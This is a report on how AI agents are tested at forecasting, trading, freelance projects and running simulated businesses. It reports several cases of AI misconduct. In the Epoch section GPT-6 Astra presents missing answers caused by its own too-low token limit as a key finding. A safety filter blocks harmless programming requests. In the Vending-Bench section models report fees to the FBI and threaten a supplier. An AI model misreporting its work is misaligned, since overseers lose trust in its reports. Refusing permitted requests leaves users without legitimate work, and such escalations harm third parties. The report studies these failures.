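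With hundreds of entrants, the winner was probably lucky as well as good, and the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

Metaculus also compares ten professional forecasters directly with the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Overall, the best systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Not all of those questions are about the economy. ForecastBench, for example, includes questions about chess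 ratings (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025).

### Trading with real money

Traders can beat the market only by knowing something the price doesn't already reflect or by being lucky, so copying the market price isn't enough.

The start-up Nof1 tests language models as traders in a contest called Alpha Arena. In the first round, which ended on 3 November 2025, six models each started with $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four lost between 42% and 59% of their money, based on the balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

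In the next round, eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks in four contests with different instructions. Each model had $10,000 per contest, or $320,000 across all eight. The models lost about a third of this money and made a profit in only 6 of the 32 results, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. The winner, xAI's Grok 4.20, made money in all four contests and gained 12% on average, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*.

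Two weeks is far too short to show that Grok is a skilled trader. Suppose a trader is skilled enough to beat the market by an average of 10% a year, which would be outstanding, and luck changes the yearly result with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Two weeks is a twenty-sixth of a year, so skill adds about 0.4%. The effect of luck grows with the square root of time, so its standard deviation over two weeks is 20 ÷ √26, or about 3.9 percentage points. The skilled trader would beat the market in about 54% of two-week periods, compared with 50% for a trader with no skill. It would take (2 × 20 ÷ 10)² = 16 years for the advantage to reach two standard errors. If eight traders with no skill competed for two weeks, the best of them would beat the market by between 5% and 6% on average.

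Grok's four profits are weaker evidence than they seem, because all four contests took place in the same market over the same two weeks. A model that tends to bet on rising prices will do well in all four contests if prices rise.

A fortnight of trading is too short to establish skill, but large losses in that time can reveal recklessness. A loss of a third is more than eight times the typical effect of luck in the example, so the models must have taken much bigger risks or paid high trading costs. One contest called for high leverage, which multiplies gains and losses. Under another set of instructions, Qwen traded 1,418 times while Grok traded 158 times.

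Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Business Standard that language models need a sophisticated scaffold and good data to have any chance. Newer models or better elicitation might improve the results. The article also cites the blog Flat Circle, which counted 11 financial contests. At least one model made money in each, but the median model was profitable in only two.

Specialist forecasting companies report better results. According to Hindustan Times, a portfolio run by the start-up FutureSearch on the prediction market Kalshi gained 6% on $100,000 after June 2026. A developer at another start-up, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, which is almost 16 doublings. About one gambler in 65,000 would win 16 fair double-or-nothing bets in a row. Kalshi and its rival Polymarket have millions of users, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict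 the future*, but few of them bet that aggressively, so luck may well not be the whole explanation. A list of every bet, with the AI's probability and the market price at the time, would be much better evidence than the final balance.

### From a forecast to a decision

An AI that loses money as a trader might still run a café well, because running a café profitably doesn't require outguessing the market. An accurate forecaster can also make terrible decisions, which a test that grades only forecasts would miss. Suppose a system knows that a bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. If it bets everything it has five times in a row, it has a 92% chance of ending up with nothing.

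Forecasting tests also leave out the effect of the decision itself, the problem described by the Lucas critique. Predicting the price of oil doesn't change it, but a café manager considering a higher sandwich price needs a conditional forecast of what will happen if the café charges 5 euros. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A year later, experts at the institute still thought the systems were behind the best human forecasters on these questions.

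Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a manager. Cafés that charge 5 euros for a sandwich may sell more than cafés that charge 4, because they are on busier streets. Someone who knows only that a café charges 5 euros should predict higher sales, but raising a café's price would probably reduce its sales. Testing whether a system understands this is hard because nobody can rerun last month at a different price. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which a tester can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) is another forecasting benchmark set in a simulated world.

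There is still a good case that skill in prediction carries over to action, because much of deciding consists of forecasting the result of each option and choosing the best. AI can do this on a scale that would be too expensive with human forecasters. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes, while one from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week. A café's agent could forecast the profit at twenty different sandwich prices, try the most promising one and use the actual sales to correct its forecasts. The pricing task in EconEvals is a simple version of this, since the agent's own prices affect what it sells, and newer models do better at it.

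Like the argument from general intelligence, this case is weaker for a five-year lease than for daily orders, because the Metaculus Cup lasts only four months and AI forecasters haven't been around long enough for anyone to check their long-term predictions. An accurate forecast also doesn't show that the agent can fill in the supplier's order form.

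## Testing single pieces of paid work

Café owners also pay outsiders for jobs larger than a supplier's order form, such as a floor plan for a refit or a spreadsheet that compares suppliers. Testers can give a job like this to an AI agent and compare the result with what a professional delivered. They have to choose the tasks, the human work to compare against, the judge, and how much time, money and software the agent gets. These choices affect the results so much that the same model has scored 71% on one test of paid work and 2.5% on another.

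### Finding the tasks

One source of test tasks is work that somebody has already paid for. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Every project includes a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The projects are worth about $144,000 in total, and the median project took the professional 11.5 hours, though some took more than 100.

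Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work and anything that required a team or contact with the client. They also excluded jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results, and programming that judges couldn't inspect in a web browser. That left 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories.

Leaving out client contact probably raises the scores, because the agent never has to find out what the client wants. The other exclusions may lower them, because much of what remains is visual or audio work, such as product design and animation, and language models are generally better at text and code.

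OpenAI instead had experts invent the tasks for its GDPval benchmark. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, these experts had at least four years of experience in their field and 14 on average. The benchmark has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, or 1,320 in total. In one, the agent is an account manager at a medical equipment company and prepares a price quotation. In another, it writes a report for a chief of police about buying new rifles. Most of the tasks involve research and writing.

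Inventing tasks lets a tester cover many occupations, but an invented task has only the complications its author thought of. This probably makes GDPval easier than the work it represents. Some tasks also get easier over time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks treat a date that has now passed as if it were in the future. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

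Mercor designed APEX-Agents to include some of the disorder of real work. Its 480 tasks come from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each comes with a file system that contains duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients, so the agent has to work out which files matter. But Mercor also used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how far this had moved the tasks from ordinary work. A low score may therefore exaggerate how badly a system would do in an average week at a law firm.

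### Choosing the human work for comparison

The main score on the Remote Labor Index is the automation rate, the share of projects in which judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a professional freelancer's. The freelancers had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, so the standard is fairly high. Each project uses only one freelancer's work for comparison, and a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse, so the typical professional would probably score below 100%.

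GDPval also has judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer or declare a tie. In February 2026 the best result was 74%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%. If the AI and the experts had been equally good, with the same share of ties, each side would have won 43%, and the AI's wins and ties would have totaled 57%. By this measure GPT-5.2 Pro was already ahead of the experts on these tasks. But the judges' preferences don't show how bad the AI's work was in the 26% of comparisons it lost, because a quotation with clumsy wording and one with a price missing a zero would both count as losses.

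Upwork's own benchmark grades work against a list of requirements, or rubric, instead of comparing it with a competing piece of work. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes how Upwork chose 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed to their clients' satisfaction. Experts then wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked some as critical. An agent that misses any critical criterion fails the job.

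An average over all the criteria can hide such failures. Suppose two agents each do ten jobs with ten criteria per job. The first agent meets nine criteria on every job. The second meets all ten on nine jobs and none on the tenth. Both score 90%, but if every criterion is critical, the client can use nine jobs from the second agent and none from the first.

### Human judges and AI judges

Mazeika and colleagues first tried using rubrics to grade work for the Remote Labor Index, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. They now ask three people whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and go with the majority. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who helped create the index, gives the example of an attractive window design that nobody will pay for because its dimensions are wrong.

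The judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project, which isn't long to check work that took a professional a day and a half. They may have missed errors that a client would discover later, which would make the AI's score too high. To limit this problem, Mazeika and colleagues rechecked all the work that the judges had passed.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but chance alone would produce about the same agreement because they rejected almost everything. Two people who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The figure is therefore little evidence that judges would agree about borderline work, which is more common now that the agents have improved. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

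Human judges are slow and expensive, so testers would like to use AI instead. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, built an AI judge that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. As the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, its researchers adjusted the judge until it was about as strict as people had been with four earlier models, whose combined pass rate was 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models:

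| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold, giving it a higher score than human judges have given any model. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, and delivered it with a crude 3D model that didn't match. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it, and today's agents are bad at using such software. Early AI models often made mistakes that were easier to see, such as delivering an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. A judge calibrated on mistakes like that won't necessarily catch a picture faked with an image generator.

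The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for comparing them. APEX-Agents also uses an AI judge, but this is less of a worry because about 90% of its tasks ask for a written answer, which the judge only has to check for particular facts. Even on text, though, OpenAI found that its automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

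### Time, money and software

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that agents in the index's first round, in October 2025, could spend up to $30 per project. Brand and Burnham report that the agents also had only an hour, on computers with little of the relevant software installed. A human animator would struggle under those conditions too. The best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Those six were mostly small, and Manus would have earned $1,720 for them, or about $290 each, while the average project was worth $600.

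By mid-2026 the agents were tested under much better conditions. Each had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when the project needed one. The Center for AI Safety replaced its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools for developers, and let them click and type in graphical programs. It also added a second agent to act as a demanding client, which opened the files and compared them with the brief. The first agent then revised its work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The Center found this useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

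Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%. Judges could assess only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If it had failed the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6%. The Center has since changed the 16.1% figure to 15.8%.

The leaderboard doesn't show how much of the rise from 2.5% is due to the model, because it has no score for Fable 5 in the old conditions or for Manus in the new ones. There is some evidence that better conditions weren't enough by themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software, although they hadn't yet given agents a critic.

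Comparing models within the mid-2026 round is safer but not perfect. Fable 5 scored 7.5 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 when both used the same coding tool. That is about 2.5 standard errors for samples of this size, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the Center set a spending limit of $150 per project for Fable 5 and only $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text and a lower limit would have cut off many projects. The higher limit is reasonable for measuring what the model can do, but the result doesn't show how well it would do for a client with only $50 to spend.

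The automation rate doesn't include the cost of failures. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each success would cost about $950, which is more than the average freelancer charged. Actual spending was probably well below $150, since the Center set the limit high enough that few projects would reach it. At $50 per project, each success would cost about $320. The client would also have to pay someone to check which projects had succeeded.

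Even a model's name doesn't fully identify what someone tested. When Fable 5 became available again, Anthropic had added a safety filter that passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of software work fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%, because the filter also blocked harmless programming requests. Its results on professional services were essentially unchanged. A company that chose Fable 5 for programming because of its June score would therefore have gotten worse results than it expected, though a law firm probably wouldn't have noticed a difference.

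The Remote Labor Index leaderboard doesn't yet include Fable 5's successors or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They may well do better, because they are better at operating a computer, and weakness at this holds agents back in many of the projects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But an agent that is better at using design software may still produce a poor design.

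### Why the same model scores 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its comparisons on GDPval, but its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. Part of the gap may come from reasoning effort, which was very high for the GDPval result and medium for the Remote Labor Index result, but that can't explain all of a difference of almost 70 points. The scoring rules can't explain it either, since both tests have people compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success.

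The length of the Remote Labor Index projects doesn't seem to explain the models' low scores. The projects take people about 29 hours on average, compared with 7 for GDPval tasks, but when the Center for AI Safety sorted the projects by how long they had taken the professionals, the models did no worse on the long ones. The models still couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, though they could finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The APEX-Agents results also suggest that short tasks can be hard for models. Its tasks take people only two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

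The type of work clients want delivered is a better explanation. GDPval tasks mostly require text, spreadsheets and slides, while Remote Labor Index projects require things like animations, 3D models and architectural drawings. The early agents' few successes on the index included sound effects, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts, which suggests that they could do freelance work when it suited their abilities.

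Mazeika and colleagues also found that many failures happened because agents couldn't check their own work. An agent can reread a report and correct it, but to check an animation it has to watch the video and notice that the voice no longer matches the picture. Checking a video game requires playing it.

Many projects also consist of several files that have to fit together. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete and 15% were inconsistent, as when a house looked different from one picture to the next. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each file right, independently of the others, it will get a full set of ten drawings right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

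So neither number measures the share of work that AI can do. GDPval is more relevant to a café owner who wants a comparison of suppliers, and the Remote Labor Index is more relevant to one who wants drawings for a new kitchen. If the supplier invoices are scattered among five years of unsorted files, APEX-Agents may be the best guide.

### Epoch tries to automate its own staff

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested AI agents on work that its own employees do. In the first test, in February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks based mostly on his own job (*How close is AI to taking my job*). The agents failed all three, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

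In October Epoch published a larger test of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's staff marked the results by hand, using the standards they apply to one another's work. The test has an advantage over GDPval because the people who set the tasks know what they would do with the results. But it is small and limited to one organisation, and a few different tasks could have changed the averages noticeably.

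In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is 65% of the way to automating Epoch's work, because the models may have met the easier items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

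One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and an experimenter can limit how many a model may use. GPT-6 Astra set this limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' capabilities. An experienced researcher would have suspected the limit, raised it and run the experiment again.

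A café manager could make the same mistake by closing at noon and concluding from the till records that nobody in the area buys lunch. The arithmetic would be right and the report might be well written. A reader who sees only the conclusion would have no reason to doubt it, and may cut the lunch menu. Asking for a more careful analysis of the data would probably not fix the error, because the manager produced the data by closing before lunch.

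The models also had trouble with taste. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The result contained so much information that its point was lost, whereas Epoch's designer produced a simple chart. In general, the models did better when the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis, than when they had to use judgement or infer a pattern from examples.

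No task met the standard, but this result slightly understates what AI can do. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. If testers remove the tasks that AI can do, it will always look incapable on the rest. The score would be easier to interpret if solved tasks stayed in the test.

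Newer models have not changed the overall verdict. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six more, including the two in its title, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

### What a perfect score would show

An agent that scored 100% on all of these tests could do professional work for anyone able to write a clear brief, probably for much less than the usual price. Brand and Burnham expect such a system to change office jobs roughly as coding agents have changed programming. People would do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results.

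Mazeika and colleagues don't expect a system with a perfect score on their index to replace whole professions, because the tasks are self-contained and the agent has only one attempt. A human freelancer who receives a vague brief can ask what the client meant, show a draft and learn what the client dislikes. They also accept that such a system could still be worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded.

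TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from 2024, was designed to include more of the surrounding company. It placed agents in a simulated software firm where they could browse internal websites and message colleagues played by other language models. The best agent at the time completed about a quarter of the tasks. That score is now out of date, but few tests since then have required an agent to find the right colleague and ask for what it needs.

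Mazeika and colleagues take a more optimistic view of a perfect score. They argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work, without having been trained specifically for the test, would probably have much the same general mental skills as people. Unlike a calculator, it could then learn new jobs as they appeared. This is plausible, but it depends on the AI being able to do all remote work. A system could complete every project in the index without ever dealing with a client or working in a team, which are central skills for a manager.

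A defender of the tests could also point out that many jobs can be divided into self-contained tasks. Businesses already do this when they hire freelancers, and the 240 projects in the index exist because clients could describe what they wanted. Epoch did the same on a small scale when it separated chart-making from a larger job and gave it to an AI. If firms reorganised more of their work this way, a system that can only do isolated tasks could do a large part of it.

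Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* objects that real tasks come in bundles that are hard to separate, even in software development. Answering a supplier's email may take two minutes, but the person who answers it knows that the last delivery was late and that the owner is thinking of changing suppliers. Writing all this down for an agent could take longer than answering the email. The objection is weaker for large jobs, since it is worthwhile to spend an hour on a brief for a floor plan that would take a professional 20 hours. In most jobs, using a computer is also only one task among many, as Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, though he considers the newest models almost as good as human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer.

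When an open-ended problem is divided into pieces, whoever divides it does the hardest part. Someone has to notice that the café needs a new supplier before anyone can write a brief for comparing suppliers. Someone also has to check that the pieces fit together. A floor plan for forty customers and a staff rota for twenty could both meet their briefs, but the café would be short of staff on its first busy day.

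## Testing management in simulated businesses

If an agent running a simulated café orders a floor plan for forty customers, it loses money unless it also staffs the café for forty. A program simulates the customers and suppliers, so the agent can run the business for a year without risking anyone's money, and a tester can repeat that year many times.

### How a simulator works

The program stores numbers that describe the business and its market. The agent can see some of them, such as its cash and stock, but not others, such as the highest price each customer would pay. On each simulated day, the agent reads its messages and records, then acts through tools, for example by placing an order or changing a price. When it ends the day, the program calculates what customers buy, deducts the running costs and updates the numbers. The score is usually the money left after the last day.

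Chance events in a simulated business, such as rain on a Saturday, come from a random number generator. A tester who starts the generator from the same number, called the seed, gets the same chance events again.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine's sales with a simple demand model, a rule that turns a price into sales. OpenAI's GPT-4o gives each product three hidden numbers: its normal daily sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products in the machine, and adds random noise.

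Suppose cola normally sells 10 cans a day at a reference price of $2, with an elasticity of 2. A price of $2.20 is 10% above the reference, so sales fall by 20% to 8 cans. If a can costs $1 wholesale, the daily profit is $10 at a price of $2 and $9.60 at $2.20. If the supplier charges $1.50 instead, the best price is $2.25, and the daily profit is only about $5.60. Overpaying the supplier by 50 cents a can therefore costs the agent about $4.40 a day, compared with 40 cents a day for setting the price 20 cents too high.

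### A week at the vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts an agent in charge of one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It finds suppliers by searching the web and negotiates with them by email. Some ask absurd prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing to a deal. Even honest suppliers can deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent is scored only on its bank balance at the end of the year.

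The week described here is invented, but it follows these rules and uses the cola from the example above. On Monday the agent emails three wholesalers. By Tuesday one has quoted $2.40 a can, another has quoted $1.50, and the third hasn't answered. The agent offers the cheaper wholesaler $1 a can for 100 cans. On Wednesday the wholesaler accepts and the agent pays. The wholesaler promises delivery on Friday, but the cans arrive on Saturday. The agent moves 40 of them from storage into the machine, sets the price at $2, and sells 13 that day and 12 on Sunday.

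By Sunday night the agent has paid $100 for cola and $14 in fees. Perhaps $20 from card payments has reached its account, while the other $30 in sales is on its way or in the machine's cash box, which the agent has to empty. The balance is $406, which is $94 less than on Monday, but the business is doing well and has 75 cans left to sell. An agent that judged the order by the bank balance would wrongly conclude that it had lost money. In the last weeks of the year, though, the agent should stop ordering, because unsold stock adds nothing to the score.

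Accepting the first quote of $2.40 a can would have ruined the business. The agent could have made at most 90 cents a day, by selling 3 cans at $2.70, which wouldn't cover the daily fee. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did buy soda at $2.40 a can in Vending-Bench 2, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business.

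None of these steps is hard, but a full run lasts 52 weeks and takes the agent 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or roughly 60 to 115 a week.

### Simulated firms with more to manage

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has an agent run a fictional software company, NovaMind, for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Mistakes can take weeks to surface, whereas a bad price at a vending machine shows up in the next day's sales. For example, cutting the support budget saves money at once, but the cancellations and the damage to the company's reputation come later. Each customer has a hidden minimum quality for any given price, subscribes if the product meets it, and cancels on a billing date if no plan still does. Competitors raise the quality that customers expect. The agent can't see how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer this from a simulated social network and 19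 database tables of records such as orders, cancellations and support requests.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent $200,000, eight employees and a year in which to pick contracts from six clients, about a third of whom are dishonest. Once the agent accepts a dishonest client's contract, the work at least triples, so the deadline is almost impossible to meet, and missing it costs the agent 35% of the advertised fee. Dishonest clients offer good fees, so the agent can identify them only from its own record of failed contracts. It sees only its last 20 turns and the notes it writes for itself.

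The simulator in *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to an ordinary shop. Researchers at Alibaba and Yale built it, and the agent gets $80,000 to trade across borders. The products, prices, minimum orders and delivery times come from real listings on Alibaba.com. The agent needs a permit to sell in certain markets, and it has to cope with changing tariffs, answer buyers' questions and tell real market signals from rumours.

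### How agents lose the thread

The first version of Vending-Bench, from February 2025, showed how a small misunderstanding can end a business. The agent received an email giving the delivery date for its order. It tried to restock the machine that morning, but deliveries sometimes came later in the day, so it got an error where a person would have checked again in the evening.

In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 daily fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened legal action against a supplier that had delivered, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote that it was moving on to the next day instead of using the tool that advances the day, and it could not use any tools for about the last 1,300 messages.

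The same models could also do well. Sonnet started each run with $500 and finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. In its best run, it detected that sales rise at weekends. Its worst run ended with $476, the starting balance minus twelve daily fees.

Limited memory is a possible cause of the breakdowns, but the evidence for it is weak. The agents saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history, so if a full memory caused the breakdowns, they should have started around the time it filled up. Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after that point on average, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before it. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17, though that is too few models to rule out a link. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history. Similarly, in a later study by He and colleagues, three of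 the four models tested did best when they could see 30 turns, and all four got worse as the number of turns rose beyond their best setting.

An agent's notes seem to matter more. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average in YC-Bench, $1.27 million, and typically had a list of dishonest clients by about its 25th turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also took notes but didn't follow them. In one run it wrote a rule to do one task at a time, then accepted four contracts in the next turn. It went bankrupt in two of its three runs. The benchmark's instructions to run several tasks at once when possible may be partly responsible.

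Gemini 3 Flash took almost no notes and repeated the same four commands every turn. It failed all 12 contracts it accepted from dishonest clients, yet it averaged $394,000 and never went bankrupt. With this steady routine, it earned more than Sonnet, which made better plans but didn't follow them.

The best recent models no longer break down like this when running a simulated vending machine business. Andon Labs reports that the top models in Vending-Bench 2 keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year and are good at getting low prices from suppliers. In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515 over five runs. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 over six runs, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

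### What to compare a score with

In a simulated business, the programmer decides how easy it is to earn money, so turning $500 into $15,515 may be less impressive than it sounds. When Chen and colleagues weakened the competitors in CEO-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally made more money, and it did much better with no competitors. A score should therefore be compared with a baseline from the same simulator.

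The easiest baseline is to do nothing. An idle agent in Vending-Bench 2 can pay its fee for 250 days and goes bankrupt soon afterwards, so any positive balance beats it. In YC-Bench, an idle firm would spend its $200,000 on wages within about five months, so a model that finishes the year with $150,000 has lost money but still beaten the baseline.

Chen and colleagues used a fixed rule that doesn't involve a language model. It keeps prices and usage limits constant, concentrates advertising and product development on a few groups of customers, and adjusts server capacity to recent use. The rule finished with $15.8 million. Of the 16 models, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished above the starting $1 million, and none matched the rule.

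This comparison is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings of the rule in the simulator and reported the best one, while the models got no such practice. The result does show that NovaMind can make millions without constant changes of strategy once somebody has found the right prices and customers. A tester could compare the rule and the models more fairly by tuning the rule on one seed and scoring it on another, or by letting the models practise as well.

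Pan and colleagues wrote more elaborate strategies for Business Arena, using only information available to the agents. The best one estimates the demand for each product and the profit on each trade route, updates these estimates as sales come in, and uses them to set prices, advertising and new orders. It finished with $436,195. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged $188,488, and the weakest, MiniMax M2.5, averaged $20,856. The expert strategy shows that much more profit was available, but not what a human shopkeeper would have made, because an expert can test and revise a strategy before using it, while a shopkeeper gets one attempt at the year.

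| Simulator | Starting money | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | $15,515 (average) | about $63,000 (estimate for a strong human strategy) |
| CEO-Bench | $1 million | $12.6 million (best run) | $15.8 million (tuned fixed rule) |
| Business Arena | $80,000 | $188,488 (average) | $436,195 (expert strategy) |

The $63,000 figure is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI, which republishes the leaderboard. It is often treated as a human baseline, but it doesn't come from people playing the game. Epoch therefore goes too far in concluding that the top models reach only a small fraction of "skilled-human performance". GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of the estimate, but an experienced shopkeeper might earn more or less than Astra.

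Backlund and Petersson tested one person on the first version. This person played for five hours with the same tools as the models and finished with $844, while Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini averaged $907. But the person's run covered only 67 simulated days. Judging by how long the models kept selling, Sonnet's runs lasted about 124 days on average and o3-mini's about 107. The profit per day was therefore roughly $14 for Sonnet, $5 for the person and $4 for o3-mini.

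At that person's pace, a simulated year would take about 27 hours, and perhaps longer in the harder second version. Ten experienced shopkeepers could provide a proper baseline in a few weeks.

### Average, best and worst runs

The table shows each model's best CEO-Bench run out of three. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in its best run but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, so its average was about $3.8 million. All three runs used the same seed, which suggests the difference came mostly from the model's own choices. Someone using the model to run a company would get only one run and couldn't pick the best of three.

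Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but its best run ended with only $365,000. An investor with shares in fifty companies might still prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, because one huge success can pay for several failures. The owner of a single café would probably care most about the worst run.

Averages can also hide bankruptcies. In YC-Bench, five of the 12 models made a profit on average over three runs, but only three consistently finished with more than they started with. Kimi K2.5 made a profit on average despite going bankrupt in one of its runs. Pan and colleagues ran each model ten times, which better shows how often models do badly. The agent lost money in 51% of all runs, and only four of the 15 models kept their starting capital every time.

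More runs make a ranking more stable within one simulator, but the ranking may still be different in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of 15 in Business Arena, but in YC-Bench it went bankrupt in two of three runs and lost money on average. It never wrote a note in YC-Bench, although notes were its only long-term memory there. In Business Arena it could write and save programs, and it wrote one that recalculated its prices for each country.

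Results also depend on the scaffold. Chen and colleagues ran most agents in a simple one they built, which cleared the history every simulated week and kept only a memory file. Claude Fable 5 took fewer actions per day and made less money when they ran it in Claude Code instead, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. They suspect that these tools' instructions are too focused on software engineering. The Center for AI Safety chose the same tools to get better results on freelance projects, so a scaffold that improves a model's performance on one test may reduce it on another.

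### Tracing profit to single decisions

Pan and colleagues trace each gain or loss back to the action behind it and the information the agent used, because a final balance doesn't show which of the thousands of decisions earned the money. In one example, a tariff suddenly changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new rate, paused its sales to the United States and later reopened them on terms that shifted the tariff to the buyer. The resulting order earned $2,136. MiniMax M2.5 charged the same price in every country without checking the new tariff, and lost $34 on its order.

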